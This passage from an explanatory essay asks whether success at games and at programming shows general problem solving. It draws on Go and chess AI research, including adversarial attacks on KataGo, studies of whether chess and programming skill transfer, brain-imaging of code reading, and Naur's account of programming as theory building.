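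Success at unfamiliar games would be strong evidence of general problem solving, but failure is harder to interpret. NYU Tandon reports the view that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. Yet models that fail at games already write useful programs. Togelius and colleagues explain this by treating programming as a game that the models have practised heavily. They also say that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen, but this describes the models available when they wrote, and scores on some unfamiliar games have risen quickly since. Popular Science mentions a partial exception, Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which adds a language model's reasoning to a game-playing system. The company says it can play some 3D games it did not train on.

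Other proposals also surprise the system but need less equipment. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, an opinion piece, suggests revealing the rules of a strategy game in plain English only when play begins, and failing any system that breaks one. Self-play cannot prepare a system for this, because self-play requires the rules before training starts. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) goes further and proposes changing the rules during play, without warning and without giving the agent earlier data or a model of the game. Rules change outside games too. When tax law changes, for example, a company still has to send correct invoices.

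### What chess and Go supply

Chess and Go give a learning program known rules, a perfect simulator, an automatic score and unlimited retries. Plaat observes that the rules of a game limit its scope, which makes games better to study first than the full complexity of reality. The invoice program from section one has some of these advantages, but only for part of the job.

| Condition | Chess and Go | The invoice program |
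|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Short, complete and fixed | The programming language has fixed rules. Tax rules change, and the client may never have written down some requirements |
| Perfect simulator | The rules are enough to build one | A computer can run the program exactly, but cannot predict how customers or a tax office will respond |
| Automatic score | Win, loss or draw | Only for requirements that someone has turned into tests |
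| Unlimited retries | Yes, at the cost of computing | Yes before release. Afterwards, mistakes reach customers |

The score is the most likely of the four to mislead. The two ways of rounding the tax in the earlier example gave 0.60 and 0.59. If the programmer misreads the law and writes a test that expects 0.59 where the law requires 0.60, training against that test will produce a program that reliably rounds the tax incorrectly. This can't happen in Go, because the score and the goal are the same.

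Learning from millions of retries depends on having a fast simulator. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days because each game took little computing. A company issuing 1,000 invoices a month would need about 400 years to collect as many results if it could check an invoice only by sending it and waiting for a complaint. Programmers instead learn what a correct invoice is by reading the rules and asking the accountant, and a Go program never has to do anything similar.

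These conditions explain why the method worked so well at Go, but they don't prove that it can't work elsewhere. AlphaProof's designers met all four in mathematics by translating problems into Lean. How widely the method works therefore depends largely on how many problems people can translate into a form with rules and a score, and on whether the translation leaves out the hard part.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

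Even within Go, superhuman skill proved narrower than it looked. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned by a method derived from AlphaZero's. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen version of KataGo, which could not learn during the experiment. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

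An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. Go players objected that this exploited a technicality. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule that stopped it from passing in such positions and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. The new adversary places a small living group of stones, gets KataGo to surround them with a large ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses the whole ring.

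This adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and more than 97 per cent when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it normally would, the adversary still won 72 per cent. It also won a few per cent of its games against two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. The adversary does not play Go well, and human amateurs could easily beat its first version. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the ring strategy and beat a superhuman program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

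The obvious repair is to train the program on the attack. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences:

- training on positions constructed to show the ring attack;
- repeated rounds of training in which attacker and defender each adapted to the other;
- replacing the type of neural network that Go programs normally use with a vision transformer, a different design.

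Some of the three defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, winning about 78 to 91 per cent of games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

The result is strong evidence that a program can beat champions at Go without understanding the game. A person who understands why a surrounded group dies can apply that to a ring of any size or shape. KataGo had apparently learned something that matches this principle only in the kinds of positions that arise in self-play. People have blind spots too, and theirs are harder to find because nobody can play millions of games against a human champion who never learns from them. But a human who lost a ring this way would probably see it coming in the next game, whereas KataGo had to be retrained and was still vulnerable afterward.

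### What chess does for people

Psychologists have tested the belief, older than computers, that a great chess player must be a great reasoner. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With positions of about 25 pieces from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three placed only a few correctly.

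So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered a handful of groups instead of two dozen separate pieces. Simon and his co-workers estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of such patterns. Gobet and Simon (1996) later pooled a larger number of studies and found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Even so, much of what looks like exceptional thinking at the board is knowledge of chess, which has no obvious use in a field such as tax law.

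Chess lessons might still train habits such as planning ahead. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined 24 studies of schoolchildren. On average, children who learned chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who did not, which would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63 per cent of the other group. The advantage was 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading.

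Most of the studies behind those seemingly encouraging figures used a passive control group, meaning that the other children carried on with ordinary lessons. The chess pupils had a new activity, an enthusiastic instructor and extra attention, any of which could raise scores for a while. Comparing them with an active control group, which receives a different new activity, comes closer to isolating the effect of chess.

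Sala and Gobet published two such experiments of their own in 2017. In the first, with 233 children, one group had 25 hours of chess lessons, another learned checkers and a third did neither. The three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem solving afterwards. The second, with 52 children, replaced checkers with Go and also found no significant benefit from chess. Jerrim and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial of chess lessons in 100 English primary schools and found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet reported the same pattern for music lessons and memory training, where better-designed studies found smaller effects.

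Chess players do score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, according to a 2017 meta-analysis by Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues. Since chess lessons seem to do little to raise these scores, the more likely explanation is that people who do well on such tests are more often drawn to chess or stay with it.

We can't be sure how far these findings about people apply to machines. A child who takes 25 hours of chess lessons has already practiced general reasoning for years and may have little left to gain, and a neural network might share what it learns between tasks differently from a brain. But much of the appeal of the argument from skill comes from the picture of the chess master as a powerful all-purpose thinker, which the human evidence does little to support.

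### The objection from text training

The machines that now show broad ability are language models, which learned to translate, summarise, write code and solve mathematics problems by training on text, not by playing games. AlphaGo and its successors acquired none of these abilities as they got stronger at games. Machines may have improved at both games and general tasks over the same decade because larger neural networks and faster chips helped both kinds of system, in which case neither improvement caused the other.

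Some language models have learned to solve hard problems in mathematics and code without first learning to play good chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested models that outperform most people in mathematics and coding competitions. The best reached an Elo rating of 758, about the level of an average player on the website chess.com. Another 35 models won no games against an opponent that moved at random. They lost by attempting too many illegal moves or using too many turns of conversation, never by checkmate. Newer models may play better.

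There is some evidence of influence in the other direction, from programming to games. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GTBench, a 2024 test on ten games including tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and negotiation. Models that had trained on computer code were much better at strategic reasoning in these games. The language models of that time failed at games without chance or hidden information, the kind that search programs play best, but were competitive at games involving chance.

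The main reply to this objection is that language models no longer rely on text prediction alone. In 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the same basic approach that made AlphaGo Zero strong, to train models to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually clear example. The company took a model that had learned only to predict text, gave it mathematics and coding problems, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a required format. The training included no worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics examination for secondary-school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. During training, it also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps.

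That supports the argument from method, and it refutes the simplest version of the objection, that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with today's general ability. But DeepSeek's model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and the company also reported that it had tried AlphaGo's kind of tree search without success. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek struggled to train a network to judge half-finished solutions. DeepSeek therefore carried over reinforcement learning but, at least in that attempt, not the search that had contributed so much of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

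Researchers still dispute how much the reinforcement learning added. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, given enough attempts at each problem, the original text-trained models solved more problems than the versions with extra training. They concluded that the training mostly made models quicker to find solutions they could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks led to solutions the original model never found. If they are right, scored practice can add new problem-solving ability to a model already trained on a large amount of text. Neither result suggests that the practice has to involve games, or that it would work on a model with no earlier training on text.

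## The case that programming is mainly general problem solving

How much a language model's success at programming says about its general ability depends on what kind of skill programming is.

People who see programming as mainly general problem solving think the hard part is breaking a goal into steps that are certain to work. Suppose an office wants to know how many meeting rooms it needs for a day's bookings. A programmer might notice that the answer is the largest number of meetings in progress at once. The program can then go through the start and end times in order, add one to a count at each start, subtract one at each end, and report the highest count. For meetings from 9:00 to 10:00, 9:30 to 11:00 and 10:00 to 12:00, the answer is two. But if the program handles the 10:00 start before the 10:00 end, it reports three, one more room than the office needs.

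The idea and the mistake are the same in Python, Java or C. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose language can express any algorithm, so a programmer who has found the method can write it in any of them. Even perfect knowledge of the syntax doesn't help a programmer find the method.

Experienced programmers also tend to pick up a new language much faster than they learned their first, as you'd expect if most of their skill doesn't depend on the language. But some of what they carry over is knowledge. Most widely used languages have loops, conditions and functions, so someone who knows Java already has many of the concepts of Python. Quick learning is therefore good evidence that syntax is a small part of programming, but weaker evidence that most of the rest is reasoning.

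Descriptions of what programmers do also support this view. In *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, Pea and Kurland (1984) divide programming into understanding the problem, planning a solution, writing the code, and reading and debugging it. Of these, only writing the code depends mainly on knowing the language. They also cite Fred Brooks, a well-known writer on software projects, who advised teams to spend a third of their time on planning.

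Teachers of programming are less united. *What Is Programming?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, reports a survey of 81 people involved in teaching introductory programming in Danish higher education. Asked to define programming, 36 per cent mentioned solving problems and 35 per cent mentioned writing instructions or lines of code. Asked what makes a good programmer, hardly anyone mentioned writing instructions, while a fifth mentioned problem solving and a fifth mentioned the ability to abstract and break things down. Two thirds of the respondents were course assistants, and they may have answered quickly, so the survey shows what teachers emphasise, not what the work demands.

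If programming is mainly general problem solving, reading code should engage the parts of the brain people use for all kinds of reasoning. People who reason well should learn to program more easily, and learning to program should make people better at solving other problems. Researchers have tested all of these predictions.

### Reading code in a brain scanner

In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) used functional MRI to compare activity in two brain networks. The multiple demand system, in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, becomes active during many kinds of demanding task, including mathematics, logic and holding things in memory. The language system, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people read or hear sentences. The exact location of both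 networks varies from person to person, so the researchers first located them in each participant, using a memory task with positions on a grid and a reading task with sentences and invented words.

They scanned 24 adults who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a language of picture blocks designed for children aged five to seven. Each participant read some problems as short programs and others as English descriptions of the same kind of procedure. The Python participants worked out the result of a calculation or text manipulation, and the ScratchJr participants judged whether a cartoon matched the instructions. The code and English versions required the same reasoning, so a difference in brain activity between them should come from reading the code.

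The multiple demand system responded strongly to both Python and ScratchJr. It responded more strongly to code than to the English versions, in 17 of its 20 regions for Python, even though people generally took longer on the English. The language system responded less to code than to English, and its response to ScratchJr was no stronger than its response to invented words. It responded somewhat to Python, but apparently not because of the English words in the code, since replacing the names in the programs with Japanese ones made no difference, whether or not the participants knew Japanese.

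*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020), published the same day, reports brain scans of 15 programmers with about 11 years' experience on average. During the scans, the programmers read five-line Python functions and judged whether a proposed output was correct. For comparison, they memorised scrambled lines from similar functions. Real code produced more activity than scrambled code in a network of frontal and parietal regions, mostly on the left, and in an area towards the back of the temporal lobe. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference, because the programmers answered more slowly on the scrambled code.

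Liu and colleagues then measured how far this activity overlapped with activity during four other tasks:

- judging whether two logical statements agreed, such as "If either not Z or not Y then X" and "If not X then both Z and Y";
- judging whether an unknown had the same value in two equations;
- judging whether two sentences had the same meaning;
- picking the odd digit out of three, a standard test of attention and control.

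The overlap with logic was significantly greater than the other overlaps, which did not differ reliably from one another. Only half of the programmers showed more overlap with language than expected by chance.

The two teams agree about language but describe the reasoning differently. Ivanova and colleagues attribute code reading to general resources such as attention and working memory. Liu and colleagues found only modest overlap with the digit task, which uses those resources, and think that code draws on a narrower part of the system that also supports formal logic. Their different comparisons may explain much of the disagreement. Liu's team compared real code with scrambled code, which gives the reader nothing to work out, so they measured reading and calculating together. Ivanova's team subtracted most of the calculating. On either account, reading code has more in common with reasoning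 than with reading prose.

That supports the problem-solving view less than it first appears to. No region outside the multiple demand system responded specifically to code, so Ivanova and colleagues infer that this system also stores programmers' knowledge of code, including syntax and concepts such as loops. If they are right, activity there could mean that someone is reasoning or remembering what a command does, and the scans can't distinguish the two. The scans do rule out the simple view that knowing a programming language is like knowing French.

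Brain activity also doesn't show what limits performance. A taxi driver's visual system is busy throughout every journey, but knowing the streets may be what separates a good driver from a poor one. Knowledge could also separate good programmers from poor ones, and these experiments couldn't have detected it, because the programs were a few lines long and weren't about any particular subject. Participants didn't have to find their way around a large codebase, or write or repair anything.

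The evidence on experience is also limited. Neither team found that more skilled or experienced programmers used the networks differently, but both had too few participants to settle this. By contrast, *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses* (2024) reports that brain responses to errors of form and meaning in code vary with expertise.

### Who learns Python fastest

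Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020), in *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, followed 36 adults who had never programmed through ten 45-minute sessions of an online Python course. Before the course, the participants took tests of fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, measured with puzzles about abstract patterns), working memory, numeracy, and aptitude for learning foreign languages. The researchers also recorded the electrical activity of each person's brain at rest (EEG).

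They measured how fast each learner moved through the course. Afterwards, each learner spent up to 30 minutes programming a game of rock-paper-scissors, which three raters scored, and took a multiple-choice test on what Python's commands do and how to write them. The table shows the percentage of the variance (the differences between learners) that each ability explained. A dash means the statistical procedure left the ability out because it added too little.

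| Ability | Speed through the course | Accuracy of the game program | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 12.8 | 50.1 | 30.9 |
| Working memory | – | 7.8 | – |
| Language aptitude | 43.1 | 8.7 | – |
| Numeracy | 6.1 | – | – |
| Resting brain activity | 10 | – | 20.3 |
| All together | 72 | 66.7 | 51.2 |

Fluid reasoning and working memory together explained an average of 34 per cent of the variance across the three outcomes, compared with 17 per cent for language aptitude and 2 per cent for numeracy. The difference between the first two columns is more informative than these averages. Language aptitude was the best predictor of speed through the lessons, though Prat and colleagues note that the aptitude test consists largely of memory tasks. Fluid reasoning was by far the best predictor of writing a program that worked. This is roughly what we would expect if programming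 is mainly problem solving, since learners must absorb a lot of new material to get through the lessons and then use it to reach a goal when they write a program.

Prat and colleagues emphasise that learning to program resembles learning a foreign language, and write that language aptitude measures mattered for every outcome. For the knowledge test, this is true only if the brain recordings count as a measure of language aptitude, because the ordinary aptitude test was not retained as a predictor. The researchers count the recordings because similar ones had predicted language learning before.

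The exact percentages are not very reliable. The procedure adds one ability at a time and attributes to it only the variation that the earlier ones left unexplained, so when two abilities overlap, their shared contribution is counted under the one that enters first. For speed through the course, the procedure attributed more than three times as much variation to language aptitude as to fluid reasoning, even though fluid reasoning had the stronger correlation with speed when each was taken separately (0.66 against 0.56). With so few learners, replacing a handful of them could have changed the order.

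*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) describes similar evidence from a larger study. Researchers gave 1,251 Spanish pupils a test of computational thinking, which is close to what the paper calls programming skill. Scores correlated with problem-solving skill at 0.67 and with reasoning at 0.44.

Still, people who reason well learn many things faster, including things that are mostly knowledge. In Prat's study, fluid reasoning was also the best predictor of scores on the knowledge test, which asked for facts about Python. So a link between reasoning and learning to program doesn't prove that programming consists of reasoning. The rock-paper-scissors task left out much of what might matter in professional work. Everyone knows the rules of the game, and the instructions had already divided part of the job into steps. Differences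 in reasoning may also matter much more after seven and a half hours of lessons than after ten years of programming.

### Whether learning to program improves other thinking

Teachers once claimed that Latin and logic trained the mind in general, and by the 1970s some were saying the same about programming. The best-known advocate was Seymour Papert, one of the creators of Logo, a language in which children write commands that move a "turtle" to draw shapes. Papert thought children would pick up powerful general ideas by exploring Logo, without organised teaching. Other supporters expected children to become more rigorous, get better at planning and dividing problems into parts, and treat mistakes as fixable.

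Pea and Kurland (1984), in *On the Cognitive Effects of Learning Computer Programming*, reject both this view and the opposite one, that learning to program is just accumulating commands and syntax rules. They argue that teaching programming as a set of facts often leaves students unable to program properly. But they see little reason to expect general benefits to appear on their own, because even adults often fail to notice that two problems have the same logical structure when the details differ.

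They had also tested the claim about planning in two experiments, each lasting a year, at a private school in Manhattan. Classes of children aged 8 to 9 and 11 to 12 learned Logo, while other classes in the same grades did not. In the first experiment, the children planned how to get a list of classroom chores done. In the second, a year later, they gave commands to an on-screen robot that carried out the chores. The children who had learned Logo planned no better than the others in either experiment, although the robot task looks quite similar to programming.

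These results count against Papert's idea that the benefits come without organised teaching, but they leave open whether programming can improve planning. Pea and Kurland thought it very plausible that it could if teachers explicitly taught thinking skills alongside it, and said nobody had yet tried that experiment. In The Daily Papert's *New Theories for New Learnings*, Papert objects that it is meaningless to look for "the effect" of programming. He has a point, since children can do very different things in a programming class. But if the benefits depend that much on the teaching, programming by itself does less to train general reasoning than its advocates had suggested.

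Other early results were more encouraging. According to *Effects of computer programming on young children's cognition* (1984), first-graders who learned to program scored higher on reflectivity and on divergent thinking, the ability to come up with varied ideas, but not on measures of cognitive development.

Scherer and colleagues later combined 105 studies with 9,139 participants, mostly schoolchildren. About half had programming lessons, which lasted 25 hours on average, and the rest were in comparison groups. The effect on skills other than programming, known as far transfer, was 0.47 standard deviations, which would put the average pupil in a programming group ahead of about 68 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.73 for creative thinking, 0.57 for mathematics and 0.37 for reasoning, but there was no benefit for literacy. This is roughly what one would expect if transfer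 depends on how much two tasks have in common, although many of the differences between skills could be due to chance.

The near-transfer effect was larger, at 0.75, but the studies behind it measured programming skill itself, so it mainly shows that pupils learned to program. There were only 13 of these studies, and the effect was just 0.29 in those that assigned pupils at random.

The far-transfer effect depended heavily on what the comparison group did. It was 0.64 when that group received no special training and 0.15 when it received other training. About 70 per cent of the results came from comparisons with untrained groups, which raises the overall figure. Chess lessons showed the same pattern.

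The smaller figure, 0.15, comes from comparisons with trained groups, and Scherer and colleagues counted a group as trained only if its lessons aimed to improve the skill in question. In one study, for example, some pupils learned to program in Scratch while others had lessons in reasoning. The figure therefore suggests that programming worked about as well as direct training in the skill, or slightly better. It doesn't mean that programming had almost no effect. The benefit over equally new lessons that didn't aim to train the skill, such as checkers or Go in the chess experiments, could be larger than 0.15.

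The estimate may be too high for other reasons. Published studies found a far-transfer effect of 0.58, compared with 0.43 in dissertations, conference papers and similar reports. Removing a few extreme results reduced the overall far-transfer effect to 0.39. Some of the improvement in mathematics may also be closer to near transfer, because several studies had children draw shapes in Logo and then tested them on geometry.

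Programming lessons probably exercise some skills that are useful elsewhere, so the claim that programming is only syntax and facts looks wrong. It is harder to infer how much of programming consists of those skills. Weak transfer from programming lessons to other tasks wouldn't refute the problem-solving view, because a person could rely on general reasoning all day without getting better at it. Strong transfer from a beginners' course wouldn't show that professional programming is mainly general problem solving either, because beginners' exercises usually deal with shapes, games and puzzles that pupils already understand. They require far less outside knowledge than a program that has to apply tax law to an invoice.

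## The case that programming is mainly knowledge of languages and subject matter

People who say that programming is mostly knowledge may mean knowledge of programming languages, or knowledge of the subject a program deals with and the software it has to fit into. They often treat these as one claim, although the evidence for one is much stronger than the evidence for the other.

The claim about languages is most plausible in the first weeks of a course, when a missing bracket can stop a program from running. The computer reports a missing bracket at once, but an invoice program that rounds tax incorrectly can run for years without an error message. The claim about subject matter is much stronger. Programmers also rely on many standard techniques, such as ways of keeping a running total, that aren't specific to one language or subject. Much of the experimental research on programming expertise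 is about these techniques.

### Why syntax is the weaker claim

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones in his essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Essential difficulties come from what the program has to do, including its rules, its data and the ways its parts affect each other. Accidental difficulties, meaning incidental rather than unlucky ones, come from the means of expressing all this, such as an awkward language or a slow computer.

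This division limits what better tools can achieve. If accidental difficulties take up a fraction f of the work, removing them all makes the work 1 ÷ (1 − f) times faster. If f is one half, a perfect language would only double a programmer's speed. A tenfold gain requires f to be at least nine tenths. Brooks doubted that the fraction was still that high, because high-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, had already removed much of the accidental difficulty.

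Syntax is an accidental difficulty in this sense. If it made up most of programming, editors that check and complete it automatically should have made the work easy. Programmers had such editors for decades before language models could write programs, and software remained slow and expensive to produce. This history supports Brooks's estimate, which was an experienced manager's judgment rather than a measurement.

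His argument doesn't show that the rest of programming is domain knowledge. He counted complexity among the essential difficulties, and keeping track of many interacting parts looks like reasoning. He also counted conformity, the need to fit rules and systems that other people designed, often for reasons a programmer could not work out. One example is the European VAT rule for cross-border invoices.

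Research on memory also counts against the syntax claim. *Expert Programming Knowledge* (Détienne, 1990), a review of psychological studies, describes an experiment by Adelson in which people recalled programs. Novices grouped the lines by syntax, while experts grouped lines that did the same job or worked in a similar way. *Learning and Teaching Programming* (Robins, Rountree and Rountree, 2003) reports that experts organise their knowledge by function, such as the underlying algorithm, rather than by details of the language.

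### The stock of standard techniques

Chess masters remember real positions well but random ones badly. Several researchers have repeated the experiment behind this finding with programs instead of positions. In one version, according to Détienne, experienced programmers recalled a program better than novices did, but lost this advantage when the lines were out of order.

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich of Yale proposed that experienced programmers' knowledge includes programming plans, which are stock program fragments for common jobs such as counting. They thought experts also know rules of discourse, which are conventions for combining plans. One such rule is that a variable's name should reflect what the variable does.

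To test this, they removed a line from a short program and asked people to fill the gap, without telling them what the program was for. Each program had a conventional version and a version that worked but broke a convention. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, used the same task and give a clear example. Their program reads numbers until someone enters 99999, which is a signal to stop, and then prints the average of the numbers before it. In simplified form, the two versions were:

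| Part of the program | Conventional version | Unconventional version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value of the sum | 0 | −99999 |
| Starting value of the count | (missing line) | (missing line) |
| Repeat until the number is 99999 | Read a number. Unless it is 99999, add it to the sum and add 1 to the count | Read a number, add it to the sum and add 1 to the count |
| At the end | Print the sum divided by the count | Print the sum divided by the count |

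In the conventional version, the count should start at 0. The unconventional version adds the stop signal to the sum and counts it as well, so the sum has to start at −99999 and the count at −1. If someone enters 4, 6 and 99999, the sum ends at 10 and the count at 2, which gives the right average of 5. If the count started at 0, it would end at 3 and the average would be 3.33.

Of the 47 people who saw the conventional version, 37 (79 per cent) filled in the right line, compared with only 3 of the 44 (7 per cent) who saw the unconventional version. The unconventional program should have been easier by standard measures of complexity, because it is shorter and has fewer nested parts. The three who solved it took about four minutes on average, while those who got it wrong took 2.4 minutes.

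These participants were students near the end of at least their second semester of programming, so "expert" overstates their experience. The 1984 work compared novices with more experienced programmers. In Détienne's account, the experienced group did better overall, but their performance dropped more than the novices' did when a program broke the conventions, and they tended to fill in the conventional line even where it was wrong. *Inflexibility of experts* describes a similar effect in chess. When a problem had both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one, the familiar solution reduced experts to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

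Conventions also help experienced readers infer what a program's author intended. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Tacit Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1982), programmers filled in a missing line in a program that printed ten square roots. The line had to supply the next number, and the program made any negative number positive before taking its root. Most of the more advanced programmers wrote a line that read the number as input, since a check for negative numbers would otherwise be pointless. They kept to this answer even when another line suggested a different one, while novices were more easily swayed.

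These experiments are good evidence that programmers read code largely by recognising familiar pieces, but weaker evidence that they can't understand code without them. The instructions asked for the line that most reasonably completed the program, and it isn't foolish to guess that an unknown author followed the usual practice. Many more people would presumably have found the −1 if they had been told the program's purpose or been able to run it.

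*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports on a task that left less to guess, in which 50 computer science students predicted the exact output of short functions for a given input. When researchers gave the variables and functions misleading names, which breaks the rule of discourse about names, beginners fell from 34 to 26 per cent correct, but the most experienced students rose from 40 to 56 per cent. The rise could easily be chance, because the students were spread over three levels of experience and five versions of the code, so each figure rests on few answers. Still, the experienced students showed no sign of the collapse that Soloway and colleagues had seen. The best language model tested fell from 64 to 52 per cent, which suggests that it relied on the names. All the models were small, with at most about eight billion adjustable numbers, so larger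 ones may behave differently.

Programmers who don't recognise a piece of code can step through it with example values, and Détienne reports that experts often do. In an experiment she ran with Soloway, they did so even with conventional programs when checking for unexpected interactions. They typically did this with programs that compute an average, apparently because they knew from experience that a counter in a loop often causes trouble and used that knowledge to decide where to reason. *An Exploratory Study of Writing and Revising Explicit Programming Strategies* (2020) cites studies in which a good strategy affected success more than knowledge of plans did.

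So experienced programmers solve fewer problems from scratch than an outsider might suppose. But they mostly remember techniques, such as keeping a running total, rather than syntax or knowledge of a subject. A running total works in much the same way in Pascal and Python, and a bank and a hospital can both use one.

### Knowledge of the subject

There is less experimental evidence about domain knowledge. Détienne asked experts to recall a stock-management program after they had debugged it. One remembered a separate part for creating new records, which the program didn't have, presumably because such systems usually do. A single person's slip proves little, but it suggests that readers draw on their knowledge of stock management as well as their knowledge of code. *PLAID* (2025), a paper on a tool for programming teachers, describes a course that taught beginners plans from one application,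 collecting data from web pages. The plans made such programs accessible to them.

Working programmers tend to argue this from experience. James Shore, a software developer, wrote *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming* (2022) in response to excitement about AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for contest programming. He describes the core of the job as analysing what people want and expressing a solution that is clear, unambiguous and easy to change, and he calls algorithms and mathematics "a very small part of this work". He gives no measurements, and other programmers, such as those who write graphics engines, might disagree.

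Even if Shore is right, the rest isn't necessarily knowledge. He calls it analytical thinking, and working out what a client wants from a vague and contradictory description can be a hard problem. His account is a reason not to equate programming with contest puzzles, but it fits the problem-solving view about as well as the knowledge view. Thayer (2020) supports the knowledge view more directly, pointing out in *Practical Knowledge Barriers in Professional Programming* that university computer science departments don't teach some of the practical knowledge that programming jobs require.

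Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, tried out ChatGPT when GPT-4 was current and concluded that domain knowledge was its "secret sauce", because that knowledge could fill the gaps in a vague request. On his site Essence of Software, he describes giving it one person's entry from a family tree that his father kept in a huge text file. The entry used unexplained codes, such as "0001 chld 02 0505 0014". ChatGPT worked out that person 1 had a second child, person 505, whose other parent was person 14. After further instructions, it produced about 100 lines of code, and Jackson found no errors in them.

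In a second trial he asked for the same program in two ways. He first described it abstractly, as nodes with connections and attached items. The code made connections one-way, so a user could read a friend's posts but the friend might not be able to read the user's. When he asked instead for friends and posts in a social media app, friendship ran both ways. The code also let users read their own posts, which he hadn't requested but would have wanted.

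The comparison is imperfect because rewording the abstract request in terms of connecting one node to another also made the connections run both ways, and Jackson doesn't report repeated trials. But the exception for a user's own posts is hard to explain unless ChatGPT used some knowledge of how social media works. Knowledge didn't solve every problem. The family tree came out too tangled to read, and ChatGPT couldn't fix the layout without much more prompting. Jackson was unsure whether a richer set of ideas about family trees would have helped.

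### Naur's theory of the program

Jackson's examples concern subjects that people have written about at length. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur was more interested in what programmers know but never write down. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program fits the activity it serves, which he calls a theory. People who have this theory can say which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, justify the way each part is written, and see how best to change the program when the world changes.

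His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. A second group of programmers set out to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. They had the full program text, extensive written discussion of the design and personal advice from the original group. In several major proposals, they still ignored facilities that the documents discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made that structure useless.

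Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitors industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documentation and training, but they regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily clear up.

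In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dies when that team breaks up, even if computers still run it. He calls rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and would usually prefer that a new team start afresh. Two cases that he knew from experience or from colleagues are limited evidence for such a strong claim. He also softens the claim by allowing that a team trying to revive a program might end up with a different theory from the original. For many practical purposes, that could be good enough.

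Naur thought nobody could fully write a theory down because it depends on seeing similarities between situations, and people can't state the criteria for these similarities, just as they can't for recognising a face. Neural networks have since learned to recognise faces from examples, so a lack of written rules doesn't prevent machines from learning a skill. But the networks need suitable examples, and a program's text shows what its programmers decided but often omits the alternatives they rejected and their reasons.

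Naur therefore supports the knowledge view only in part. He agrees that what programmers know about the program and its setting matters more than the code they write. But he describes this knowledge as a theory that programmers build by working on the problem, not a store of facts that someone could look up. They show that they have it by handling unforeseen demands.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

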